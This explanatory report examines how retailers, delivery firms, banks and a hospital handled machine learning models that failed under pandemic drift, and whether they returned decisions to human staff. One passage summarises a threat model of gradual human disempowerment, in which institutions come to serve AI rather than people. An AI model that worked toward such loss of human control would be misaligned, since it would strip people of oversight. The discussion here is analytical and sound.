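# Firms that went back from machine learning models to human judgment in the COVID-19 shock of 2020

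## What broke in 2020 and what a return to human judgment means

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. By 2020 many retailers, manufacturers and banks used such models for decisions that recur thousands of times a day, such as how much of a product to order or whether to approve a card payment. When governments closed shops and workplaces that spring to slow the spread of COVID-19, customers' buying habits changed within days, and many of the models began to produce bad results. Some firms then returned decisions to their staff. How many firms did so, and how much they took back from the models, is harder to establish than news coverage from the time suggests.

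The change in behavior is well documented. Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (MIT Technology Review, May 2020) reported that phone cases, phone chargers and Lego dropped out of Amazon's top ten searches in a few days. By mid-April, the ten most common searches were all for toilet paper, paper towels, masks or disinfectant.

### What the models did before 2020

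A demand forecasting model uses an item's past sales, usually along with prices, promotions and the calendar, to estimate how many units customers will buy in each coming day or week. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, describe methods ranging from simple averages to machine learning. Buyers use the forecast to decide what to purchase, and warehouse managers can use it to staff shifts. Human judgment was already part of forecasting before the pandemic. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research and practice, cites survey evidence that practitioners made 55.6 percent of forecasts by combining a statistical method with judgment.

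Stock ordering systems turn the forecast into an order. A common rule, which *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) sets out, is:

order = forecast demand over the lead time + safety stock − inventory position

The lead time is the wait between placing an order and receiving it. Safety stock is extra inventory that covers errors in the forecast, and the inventory position is what the firm has on hand plus what is already on its way. A shop that expects to sell 100 units a week, waits two weeks for deliveries and keeps a safety stock of 50 aims for an inventory position of 200 + 50 = 250. If it has 120 units in the back room and 60 on a truck, it orders 250 − 180 = 70. In a fully automated system, that order goes to the supplier without anyone reviewing it.

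Fraud detection models use the details of a card payment to estimate the probability that it is fraudulent. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system they studied with Worldline, a payments company. The system codes each payment as 32 numbers, including the amount and the terminal, and scores it. Each day it sends the 100 riskiest cases to human investigators, who contact the cardholders, and the cardholders' answers become new training data. Only about 0.2 percent of the payments were fraudulent, so the main task was choosing which ones to investigate. Other systems approve or decline a payment immediately.

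A credit scoring model does something similar for loans. It uses an applicant's borrowing and repayment history, income and sometimes bank transactions to produce a score that represents the chance of repayment. The lender uses the score to approve or refuse the loan, or to set its size and interest rate. Banks also use estimates of default to decide how much to set aside for future losses.

### Drift

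All four kinds of model work only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Researchers call a failure of this condition drift and distinguish two forms, data drift and concept drift, though Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) complain in *Time to Retrain?* that the literature uses the two terms interchangeably. They define data drift as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, P(X), while the relation between those inputs and the outcome it predicts, P(y|X), stays the same. In concept drift, P(y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

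An online grocer that predicts order size from the customer's age and household could face data drift in lockdown, when thousands of people over seventy start to shop online. A seventy-five-year-old living alone buys what such customers always bought, but the training data contain very few of them, so the predictions for this group are poor.

A waiter's loan application illustrates concept drift. In January 2020, a waiter with a steady job and no missed payments was a safe borrower. By April the restaurant had shut, and he was much more likely to default, even though the entries on his application were the same.

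The two can occur together, and Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) concluded in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that they did in the pandemic. Around 35 percent of the banks in their Bank of England survey reported that model performance had suffered.

A firm can see data drift in its inputs the day it happens, but it can detect concept drift only after outcomes arrive, and that wait varies widely. A grocer knows by evening what it sold. Card companies block most compromised cards within a week to ten days, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), so a fraud model's training data run about that far behind. A lender may wait months for the first missed payment. Monitoring software does not always shorten the wait, because many tools described as detecting concept drift monitor only the inputs, as Pham and colleagues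 point out.

A disruption can also make factors important that a model's designers never included, as Hollister noted in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, written during the first months of the pandemic. For example, the head of Nozzle, a consultancy for Amazon sellers, told Heaven that delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy. A model with no column for delivery time cannot learn this from new data alone, however often its owners retrain it.

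### A worked example

The basic difficulty shows up in a simple forecasting method, the four-week moving average, which forecasts next week's demand as the mean of the last four weeks. Suppose customers have been buying 100 units of toilet paper a week. Demand jumps to 400 in week 1, stays there through week 8, and falls back to 100 in week 9.

| Week | Demand | Forecast | Forecast minus demand |
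|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| 2 | 400 | 175 | −225 |
| 3 | 400 | 250 | −150 |
| 4 | 400 | 325 | −75 |
| 5 to 8 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 400 | +300 |
| 10 | 100 | 325 | +225 |
| 11 | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| 12 | 100 | 175 | +75 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The forecast for week 2 is (100 + 100 + 100 + 400) / 4 = 175, and each later week replaces another of the old 100s. A shop that buys the forecast quantity each week ends up a total of 750 units short after demand rises and buys 750 too many after it falls. Both errors occur because the average still includes weeks that no longer resemble the present.

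The ordering rule helps by subtracting leftover stock, but lead times make the problem worse again. Suppose deliveries are slow enough that the firm wants four weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order, ignoring safety stock. In week 1 the forecast rises by 75, so the target rises by 300, and the firm orders 400 units to replace what customers asked for plus 300 to reach the new target. It orders these 700 units every week for four weeks, although weekly demand never exceeds 400. When the surge ends, it has 1,600 units in stock or on order, enough for sixteen weeks of normal sales, and it then orders nothing for twelve weeks. Operations researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017) analyze it for this ordering rule with a moving-average forecast in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, and call the moving average "industrially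 popular".

The example makes the forecaster's job easier by assuming that the firm knows demand was 400. If the shelf held only 100 units and later customers left without buying, the sales records show 100, and the forecast does not change until a person who saw the empty shelf corrects the data.

Machine learning models are more elaborate, but they depend on the past just as much, and sometimes more. A random forest, a common type, forecasts by averaging outcomes from its training data. If weekly sales in those data never exceeded 150, it cannot forecast 400, whatever its inputs.

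### What a firm could do about it

A firm whose toilet paper forecast reads 175 when customers want 400 has several options. In order of how much of the decision they return to people, they are:

1. Retraining. Engineers fit the model again on newer data, perhaps giving recent weeks more weight. People work hard, but the model goes on setting every order.
2. Override. A planner changes one output, replacing 175 with 400 for one product in one shop, and the model keeps running for everything else.
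3. Overlay. A manager applies one judgmental correction to a whole class of outputs, for instance by doubling the forecast for all cleaning products. A bank does the same when it adds an extra loss provision to every loan it has made to a hotel.
4. Replacement by a simple rule. The firm sets the model aside and orders by a formula that people chose and can follow in their heads. Managers quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* described asking "What did we ship yesterday?" and also using moving averages, whose four-week lag looks short beside a model trained on years of data.
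5. Pause with manual decisions. The firm stops using the model's output for a time, and employees settle each case themselves.

Everything from override to pause is a form of reversion, in which people, or a simple rule they chose, make a decision that a model had been making. Retraining does not count as reversion. The steps are ranked by who decides the individual case, not by how much money is at stake, so one overlay on a bank's hotel loans can have a larger financial effect than a thousand overrides of toilet paper orders.

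Clear examples of organizations pausing a model are rare, and one of the best comes from outside business. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) describes a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. During the pandemic, it flagged more than twice as many patients as before, and the University of Michigan's health system stopped using it. Doctors and nurses could carry on without it because they had been examining the patients all along.

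In card fraud, by contrast, investigators who checked 100 payments a day at random would find about one fraud every five days at Worldline's fraud rate of 0.2 percent. The normal fallback in that business is an automatic default, with no human decision. When a fraud system takes too long over a purchase, the purchase generally goes through, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018).

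A firm can also stop the activity that the model served, as when a lender closes a product to new applicants or a shop stops selling a line. People make that choice, but only once, and afterwards no cases are left to judge. Counting it as a return to human judgment would overstate how much judging people did.

### Why reports that humans stepped in are hard to read

Journalists in 2020 described these responses in words that could apply to nearly all of them. Heaven's article mentions firms "stepping in with a manual correction when needed", which could mean an override, an overlay or a change to the program. Its most specific case is Featurespace, which sells fraud detection software. The founder said its engineers had to "step in" to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of the same article by the education company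 DeepLearning.AI, describes Featurespace as revamping its models and groups it with firms that were scrambling to retrain theirs. Both accounts are fair, but neither describes a person judging payments that the software used to judge.

Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, is at most a borderline case of reversion, because no decision moved from a model to a person. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reported that the company's director of data science said "having humans there" had helped it through the change in taste. But those humans, thousands of stylists who receive recommendations from an algorithm, had always made the final choice of what to send. The shock changed how much they could rely on the recommendations.

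Part of the trouble is that a report of people "stepping in" shows only that they were busy. To place a case on the list above, one has to know who or what decided the next order, payment or loan. Company records might not show this either. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which planners' manual adjustments went undocumented. Planners also adjusted forecasts routinely before the pandemic, so overrides reported in April 2020 are evidence of a return to human judgment only if they were more numerous or larger than in April 2019.

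### Fallback capability

To move decisions from a model back to people, a firm needs fallback capability, meaning what it takes to run a process acceptably without the model. Fallback capability has five parts.

Skill is the ability to make the decision unaided, for example to set a sensible order quantity from a sales sheet. Repairing the model is a separate ability, which many firms also lacked. Heaven traced many of the problems of 2020 to businesses that had bought machine learning systems without knowing how to maintain them. Tools are what people use to carry out a decision, such as an ordering screen that accepts a typed number. Staff time is the hours people can spare for the task. Information is what they must know about the case, including facts that never reach the model, such as which supplier has just closed. Authority is permission to depart from the model's output. A buyer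 may lack it even when everybody agrees the forecast is wrong, because in most retail organizations one team owns the forecast and several others use it, as *A Simulation Environment and Reinforcement Learning Method for Waste Reduction* (2022) notes.

A firm can have most of these and still be unable to return fully to human judgment. A hypothetical wholesaler supplies corner shops with 6,000 products and orders every one of them daily. Its six buyers all ordered by hand before the firm bought its model, and they are still good at it. The old order screens still work, yesterday's sales arrive each morning, and suppliers answer the telephone. The head of buying has told the team to ignore the model whenever they see fit. The firm has the skill, tools, information and authority it needs, but not enough time. At two minutes a product, the daily orders take 200 hours, and six buyers working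 eight hours each have 48. They can order 1,440 products by hand, and the other 4,560 are either ordered using the model's numbers or not ordered at all.

The same six people could manage an overlay, which applies a single correction to a whole class of products. One of them could double the forecast for 300 cleaning products in a morning, because this takes much less time than making 300 separate decisions, but nobody would have checked whether doubling was right for both bleach and oven cleaner.

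## Three readings of what happened

Some writers concluded from the failures of 2020 that firms must keep people who can step in when a model fails (the rescue reading). Others concluded that firms need models that recover faster (the repair reading). More recent work on how organizations grow dependent on AI implies that people could take over less from models today than they did in 2020 (the erosion reading).

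### Rescue: people understood what the models could not

Hollister, who teaches organizational behavior at McGill University, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in the spring of 2020. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Models fail when new cases no longer resemble their training data, and gradual updating is too slow after a large change, because a model needs a great deal of new data to learn new rules.
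2. People also struggle in a new situation, but in most cases they handle it better than a model does.
3. Firms should therefore increase human oversight in the short term, and people may have to take the lead for a while.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Hollister asserts without evidence. The premise is plausible up to a point. A store manager who watched the government announce a lockdown on television knew about it days before it would show up in the sales data. But a buyer who knows that toilet paper will sell out still has to decide how much to order, and knowing why demand is surging is little help in estimating how large the surge will be.

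Hollister also had a practical argument against relying on retraining alone. In the spring of 2020, nobody could tell whether the sudden changes in what people bought would last long enough to justify the time and expense of modeling them. If shoppers went back to their old habits in two months, a model newly fitted to panic buying would be wrong again, while a planner could withdraw a temporary correction in a minute.

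Journalists heard similar things from people in business. Heaven reported that Amazon's algorithms seemed to have started promoting sellers who handled their own deliveries, which took pressure off Amazon's warehouses. He thought such a change would be hard to make without manual intervention. Pressman's account of the stylists at Stitch Fix also suggests that people had to step in. Some of this testimony comes from people with a commercial interest in the matter. Rael Cline, who told Heaven that nobody could leave an automated system alone in such circumstances, runs a consultancy that helps sellers manage their automated systems.

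These writers also disagree about which people a firm should keep. Cline wanted a data science team that could connect events in the world to the behavior of the algorithms, while Hollister thought technical knowledge mattered less than knowledge of the business. Neither asked for buyers who could place every order by hand. The advice to "keep people able to step in" can mean keeping people who can watch and correct a model, or people who can run the process without one. Cline and Hollister mostly support the first option, which is cheaper.

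### Repair: firms fixed their models and carried on

People who build forecasting systems tended to treat 2020 as an engineering problem. Their argument has to be pieced together from several authors:

1. The models failed because their data and design no longer fitted the world, and engineers can change both.
2. Most models kept running or went through retraining, so people took over few decisions for long.
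3. People who override a model often make its output worse.
4. Firms should therefore spend their effort on models that detect a change and adapt to it quickly.

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, is a good example of the first two steps. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, describes a model that makes thousands of demand predictions a day, one for every region and half-hour. It badly underpredicted orders when restrictions began. It recovered as it adapted to the new conditions, but the company retrained it anyway to see whether it could do better. Cai, an engineering intern there that summer, does not mention anyone setting the forecasts by hand.

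Scale was a reason to leave models running elsewhere too. Lydia Hassell, a manager at the clothing manufacturer Hanesbrands interviewed by MIT Sloan Management Review, oversaw more than 100,000 forecasting models, too many for any team of planners to replace. She began running reports on their outliers at least weekly instead of monthly, and used the results to test new models. But the same article describes other companies pausing their demand models, so it supports the second premise only in part.

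To make models adapt faster, retailers can monitor them continuously and retrain them when performance drops, as Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*. They warn against discarding all data from before the pandemic, because some buying patterns persist, such as people buying buns with hot dogs. In their procedure, data scientists divide past sales into the period before the pandemic, the waves of panic buying and the steadier period afterwards. They then draw a different number of examples from each, train the model on the mixture, and adjust the proportions until it performs well enough.

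Katz, who leads a finance data science team at Airbnb, goes further in *What COVID did to our forecasting models*. Airbnb needs to forecast how much guests will book and how long before the trip they will book it, and the pandemic disrupted both. The team first added a marker for pandemic dates to the model. This helped the model fit past data but not forecast, because the pandemic was a series of different shocks and each needed its own marker. The team eventually solved the problem by having the model estimate which kinds of booking were gaining share, how large the total shift would be, and how fast it was happening along an S-shaped curve. Suppose last-minute bookings are rising from 20 to 40 percent of the total. This model can estimate that the shift is about half complete and project the rest, whereas a marker can only record that something is different.

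Katz's experience is also relevant to Hollister's doubt about modeling a change that might be temporary. Airbnb's booking volumes had largely recovered by late 2021, but the gap between booking and travel had not returned to its old pattern a year later. A firm that waited for the old pattern to return would have kept making biased forecasts. The change in demand for toilet paper was presumably temporary, but it would have been hard to tell in April 2020 which of the two changes would last.

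Katz concedes in the same article that the improved model needed several months of post-shock data, so Katz's team could test it only from July 2020. Katz writes that the early months were spent understanding the disruption. Faster models might shorten that wait, but some person or rule still has to set the numbers until the models have enough data.

The weakest step is the claim that overrides do harm, which neither Katz nor Cai makes about 2020. It comes from older research on judgmental forecasting, where results conflict. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites two studies from 1985, one of which found that people extrapolated as well as statistical methods and the other that they did significantly worse. Cai does give a reason to distrust intuition. DoorDash's engineers expected that giving less weight to data from before the pandemic would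 help, but it made no difference or did harm. However, that was a hunch about how to train a model, and a planner who knows that the local schools will close on Monday has better grounds for an override.

### Erosion: the fallback gets weaker every year

On the erosion reading, the important fact about 2020 is its date. The argument is:

1. People could take over in 2020 because firms had automated recently and only in part, so staff either remembered the work or were still doing some of it.
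2. People lose skills they do not use, and firms stop hiring and training for work that a machine does.
3. Firms hand more decisions to models each year.
4. Each further year of reliance therefore leaves less to fall back on.

The first premise fits the Stitch Fix stylists and the Michigan doctors, who had kept doing the work themselves. The second is much older than machine learning, and writers on the subject usually trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983).

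Recent papers apply the idea to AI in organizations. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that managers who remove a failed system often expect the old skills to return by themselves, even though the experienced staff have left and those who remain have lost confidence in their own judgment. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests why managers might not anticipate this. The AI's output looks adequate in routine conditions, so a firm that has let its experienced staff go can keep up its normal volume of work and discover the loss only when something goes wrong.

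*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) turns this into a standard. It counts human oversight as protection only if the firm has staffed the manual process and those staff can still work without the AI and practise often enough to keep that ability. If the manual process has deteriorated, "the fallback is fictional", whatever the firm's risk register records. The wholesaler with six skilled buyers and 6,000 products would fail on staffing alone. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests giving workers occasional tasks without assistance and tracking the results over months. If their assisted output rises while their unaided performance falls, the firm is losing its fallback.

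These are general claims about organizations. One would need to measure a grocer's buyers to show that they are worse at ordering than they were in 2020.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes the most ambitious argument of this kind, that humanity could lose control of its institutions without a sudden AI takeover. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, citizens and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to insist. The effects in the economy, politics and culture can reinforce one another until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible.

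Two steps in the economic part of the argument bear on a firm's ability to fall back on human judgment. First, a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions that AI makes faster or better will lose ground to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the second step anticipatory disinvestment: if people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to invest in the skills for it, even before AI can do the job. At a retailer, for example, an experienced buyer might retire and nobody would train a successor, because everyone assumes that next year's ordering system will make one unnecessary. The retailer would then have fewer people to fall back on before the better system had arrived.

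That application is an inference, since the paper never mentions COVID-19 or the model failures of 2020 and does not discuss manual fallback by name. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about what happens when AI works well enough that institutions no longer need people, whereas a fallback matters when AI works badly. A retailer whose forecasts have collapsed has a strong reason to bring its buyers back, and in 2020 some did. The paper describes a situation in which that reason no longer exists, so these cases do not count against it.

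*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. 2020 was an interruption, at least for the firms concerned, whose models got worse for a time. Occasional failures of that kind might slow the erosion by giving firms a reason to keep people in practice, but they might equally persuade firms to buy better models.

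### Where the readings are compatible

All three readings could be true of the same company. For example, a grocer's planners might override the model's orders for toilet paper and flour in March 2020, and its engineers might retrain the model by August. The model might then perform so well that the company does not replace the planners who leave over the next five years, so it no longer has the people it would need to step in during another shock.

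Several writers combine the first two positions. Rajeev Sharma of the consultancy Pactera Edge told Heaven that it was a mistake to set up an AI system and walk away, and Robitzki, in *Fried Circuits*, quotes him calling the pandemic "a perfect trigger to build better machine-learning models". Hollister's example of people taking the lead is Facebook, where fact-checkers identified the first cases of a false claim about COVID-19 and an AI system then found its many variations. Those first cases also served as training examples, so human judgment was a stage in retraining.

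On the engineering side, Adulyasak and colleagues see promise in letting people adjust important forecast inputs, such as expected growth. DoorDash adds human input to its forecasts because some events are too rare to build into a model. In *Has COVID-19 killed machine learning?*, Blaavand and Wyncoll considered models of human behavior worthless if they were trained before the lockdowns, and recommended better data and models whose reasoning users can inspect. Such a model may still be wrong in a crisis, but its users can see why and act accordingly, so the remedy depends on having someone available to act.

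The erosion reading also depends on part of the rescue reading, since human judgment must have worked as a fallback before it could erode. The readings conflict over how firms should spend their money. A firm that keeps a planner it needs only once in ten years also pays a salary in the other nine, and it could spend that money on monitoring and retraining its models instead. Which use is better depends on what happened in 2020 and since.

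### The questions that divide them

1. How many decisions did people take back, in retail and then in finance? If models went on making nearly all of them, there was little rescue to learn from.
2. Did people decide better than the models? The fair comparison is with the model as it stood that week, or with a crude rule such as repeating yesterday's order, because a retrained model was often months away.
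3. Did staff still have the skills, tools and time to take over? Success would support the erosion reading's account of 2020 only if it depended on how recently, or how partially, the firm had automated.
4. Does relying on models wear that ability away? A firm that has merely cut staff can hire again, but if skills decay throughout an industry there may be nobody to hire.
5. Would the same fallback be available now? Firms may have lost some of their capacity to work by hand since 2020, but they may also have models that cope better with a shock and so need that capacity less often.

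## How far retailers and other firms handed decisions back to people

Outside finance, the best evidence that firms set their models aside comes from demand forecasting. In spring 2020, several large companies temporarily stopped relying on their forecasting models and used simple rules instead. Reports of employees going back to deciding orders one at a time are much harder to find.

### Demand forecasts on hold

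Most of what is publicly known about how far firms handed decisions back to people comes from one article, *Data Science, Quarantined*, by Jeffrey Camm and Thomas Davenport in MIT Sloan Management Review. Camm and Davenport interviewed analytics directors but do not say how many or how they chose them, and they name only three. The article is therefore good evidence that certain responses happened, but not of how common they were.

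All the managers said their companies first responded by shifting effort from prediction to reports and charts describing what was happening at the time. Dan Rogers, a director at 84.51°, the analytics company owned by the supermarket group Kroger, said entire teams worked on this, often repeating their usual analyses more frequently, so that a monthly or quarterly report might be due weekly or even daily. At Ford, executives became less interested in standard dashboards and asked about particular problems, such as rail delays at the Mexican port of Veracruz.

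Managers who wanted daily reports were probably making decisions or at least checking them, because an ordering system that runs by itself does not need a manager to look at yesterday's sales. But they may have wanted the figures for decisions that no model had ever made, such as whether to close a plant.

Camm and Davenport report that companies paused their machine learning models for demand and used the previous day's shipments or a moving average instead, while watching the data for new patterns. This switch to simple rules is the clearest case of reversion in the article.

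The simple rules shared a weakness with the models. One manager said that the company's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". A closed shop sells nothing, and a model that treats those zeros as low demand will keep forecasting very low sales when the shop reopens. After eight weeks of zeros, a four-week moving average is also zero, and so is a forecast that repeats yesterday's shipments. A firm preparing to reopen needed someone who knew the reopening date to enter a different forecast by hand. The rules work better in a surge, when yesterday's shipments at least reflect the new level of demand, provided the warehouse had enough stock.

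Camm and Davenport also write that many companies kept running their automated machine learning models, which software chooses and fits with little help from a data scientist. This and the report that companies put their models on hold could both be true, because a paused model can still produce forecasts that nobody uses, so that data scientists can see how it performs on unusual data without risking any stock. But if the forecasts were still setting orders while people watched more closely, the companies had not handed any decisions back to people. Camm and Davenport say that the companies treated the pandemic as a chance to learn about their models, which fits either possibility.

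Hanesbrands is hard to classify because the article does not mention planners changing the forecasts flagged by its outlier reports. Lydia Hassell began running these reports more often, and they made the company's huge number of forecasts manageable. At a minute each, checking 100,000 forecasts takes about 1,670 hours, a week's work for 42 people. If the report flags one in a hundred, one person can check the flagged forecasts in about two days. If planners changed the flagged numbers, Hanesbrands was overriding its models. Otherwise, it was supervising them more closely but still leaving the decisions to them.

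A manager at a consumer goods company said that once its data team understood the pandemic better, it started using the models it had built for hurricanes. Camm and Davenport do not explain how these models worked, but the two situations are similar in that people stock up beforehand, shops close, and normal buying resumes later. The company had not gone back to human forecasting, because a model still produced the forecasts, but a person had to notice the similarity to choose that model. TheSimilarity was also limited, because a hurricane hits one region for a few days and suppliers can send goods from elsewhere. The article gives no results for these models.

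Other firms looked for new data. Ford's analysts tried to judge demand for cars from connected vehicles' trips, air pollution and internet searches. Craig Brabec, who ran the company's data analytics, thought that some of these measures might not predict sales but seemed to move in parallel with them. Handing a forecast from a model to people did not mean that anyone at the company knew the answer. Davenport later pointed out, in MIT Sloan's account of his remarks, that analysts who wanted to predict the effect of COVID-19 on a business first had to predict COVID-19, normally a job for epidemiologists.

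### Accounts from companies that sell AI

Heaven's report of May 11, 2020 has more examples, but no retailer describes its own experience in it. All four people it quotes by name worked for companies that sold AI products or advice. Rael Cline of Nozzle and Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge were consultants, David Excell founded the fraud detection company Featurespace, and Parry Malm ran Phrasee, which sold software that writes marketing copy.

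Their commercial interests differed. Businesses hire Pactera Edge to repair their automation, so its statement that "automation is in tailspin" was good advertising. Its chief AI officer, Ahmer Inam, had told Fortune (2020) in April that a person should always review an AI system's recommendations and make the final decision. Featurespace sold a finished product, and Excell said that the pandemic had not hit its AI too badly. He plausibly explained that people were mostly doing less of what they had done before, while the spending that looks suspicious is in new places or on expensive items. Both companies may have been right about their own customers, but their commercial interests may also help explain why, as Heaven writes, the seriousness of the problem depended on whom one asked.

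Sharma described three client companies without naming them. One supplied sauces and condiments to retailers in India and needed help when bulk orders broke the forecasts in its automated inventory system. Another produced daily investment recommendations from the tone of news articles, which had become much gloomier than usual. The third was a streaming company whose recommendation algorithms had trouble handling a rush of new subscribers. Sharma did not explain who made each company's decisions until its model was fixed. The sauce company's staff might have worked out orders by hand, or left the faulty system running until the consultants finished.

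Phrasee's software generates many possible phrases for an email or advertisement, and a neural network picks the best. By the company's account, when the pandemic began it banned phrases such as "going viral" and "stock up", along with references to discouraged activities, such as "party wear". It also removed some emojis. The neural network kept choosing from the remaining phrases. The bans were an overlay, since people made one judgment about a whole class of outputs. Phrasee's staff had always checked the software's inputs and outputs manually, even before the pandemic.

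Amazon would be the most informative case, but there is little public evidence about it. Algorithms normally handled most of its logistics, and it struggled in March 2020 to give priority to essential goods, according to Gizmodo Australia. Cline, an outsider who could not see Amazon's algorithm, guessed that the company had begun to favor sellers who made their own deliveries. If he was right, Amazon's staff had changed a rule that affected many of its 2.5 million sellers at once, rather than choosing which seller should appear at the top of each search.

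### Retraining at Instacart and DoorDash

Two delivery companies revealed enough about their models to show what happened to particular decisions. Both kept the decisions with a model.

Instacart sends shoppers into stores to collect customers' groceries. Its model predicts whether each item will be on the shelf, and when an item's score is low, the app suggests that the customer pick a possible replacement. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that from mid-March the company's accuracy measure for these predictions fell from 93 percent to 61 percent. The engineers responded by cutting the training data from several weeks to no more than ten days. They also adjusted settings that affect the model's accuracy and began scoring the hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours.

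By early June the measure had recovered to about 85 percent. It was still 15 points short of a perfect score, down from 39 points but about twice the normal 7. It is unclear how much of the recovery was due to the engineers. Panic buying eased during the spring, which should have made shelves easier to predict with any model, and Vanian gives no figure for how the old version would have done in June.

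Using ten days of data meant trading many older examples for fresher ones, as Instacart's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, acknowledged. The surge in orders made up for some of this loss. Order volume was 500 percent above the previous year's, according to Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. That is six times the volume, so ten days brought in as many orders as sixty days had a year earlier. A retailer whose sales had collapsed could not have made the same change so easily.

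Instacart's shoppers helped repair its availability model by reporting what they saw. They mark each item as found or not found, and these marks are the model's training data. When a shopper found an empty shelf, Instacart used that report to correct the model's next prediction. It did not have people predict availability by hand, which would have been impossible with hundreds of millions of items.

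Retraining did not solve the problem. Instacart later wrote, in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, that the model's design had struggled to keep up with fast-changing stock. The replacement it described let engineers use both old and new data instead of choosing between them. One component estimates an item's usual availability over 7 to 180 days, and another follows its recent trend.

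DoorDash's engineers, by contrast, significantly improved their model for forecasting meal demand by retraining it on a whole year of data instead of eight weeks. Cai concludes that the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from including months that no longer resembled the present.

The difference between the two models may explain this. Demand for meals has daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, and eight weeks of data cannot show a seasonal one. DoorDash's model also receives recent demand as an input, such as the number of orders fourteen days ago, so it can learn from a year of examples how recent demand relates to future demand and still start each forecast from the current level. Whether a jar of sauce is on the shelf depends more on what has happened in that store over the past few days. The timing also differed. Instacart changed its training data during the spring disruption, while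 DoorDash could also learn from a period of steadier pandemic demand.

DoorDash judged the result by the share of orders that came in regions and half-hours where the forecast was too high. If three half-hours bring 50, 30 and 20 orders, and the forecast was too high in the first and third, the figure is 70 percent. DoorDash wants it to stay within a set range, because customers wait for their food when forecasts are too low and drivers find little work when they are too high.

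In a three-week test, the old model stayed within the range 67 percent of the time and the new one 95 percent. Cai gives no comparable figure for the months before the pandemic or for the low point in the spring, so these results do not measure the damage from the pandemic. Some of the changes would probably have helped in any year. For example, the engineers replaced the raw date with the day of the week, which the model had not been able to derive from the date.

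When Cai's account appeared in September 2020, six months after restrictions began, DoorDash was using its new model for half of its predictions and its old model for the other half. The old model had badly underpredicted demand in the spring.

DoorDash also adds human input to its forecasts. Seo (2021) says in *Why Good Forecasts Treat Human Input as Part of the Model* that the company often needs to do this, so the practice alone is not evidence of a response to the shock.

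### A hospital that switched off its alerts

The best-documented pause was at the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off sepsis warnings from a model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software. This was a serious step because sepsis kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

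Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that there were too many. To check this complaint, the researchers counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives combined figures for all the hospitals, with week 0 starting at the first case.

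| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. But New America reported a doubling in the share of patients with an alert, while the number of alerts rose by 43 percent between week −3 and week 3. Part of the increase in the share had nothing to do with the model, because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the patients who left would have set off an alert, and nothing else had changed, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14 percent. The actual share was 21 percent, so something else must have changed too.

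There are two likely explanations. The alerts may have been detecting real danger, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill, or the model may have been wrong more often. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) take the second view in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a case of concept drift. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures which explanation is right. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, so the hospital may have had good reason to pause the system either way.

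The hospital's committee on clinical AI decided to pause the alerts, so people certainly overruled a model. It is less clear that they took a decision back from it, because the model had only flagged patients for doctors and nurses to assess. After the pause, staff had to notice the signs without the alerts. Neither paper explains what, if anything, replaced the alerts or whether the hospital turned them back on. Earlier warning systems had used simple clinical rules, and the hospital could have returned to one of those.

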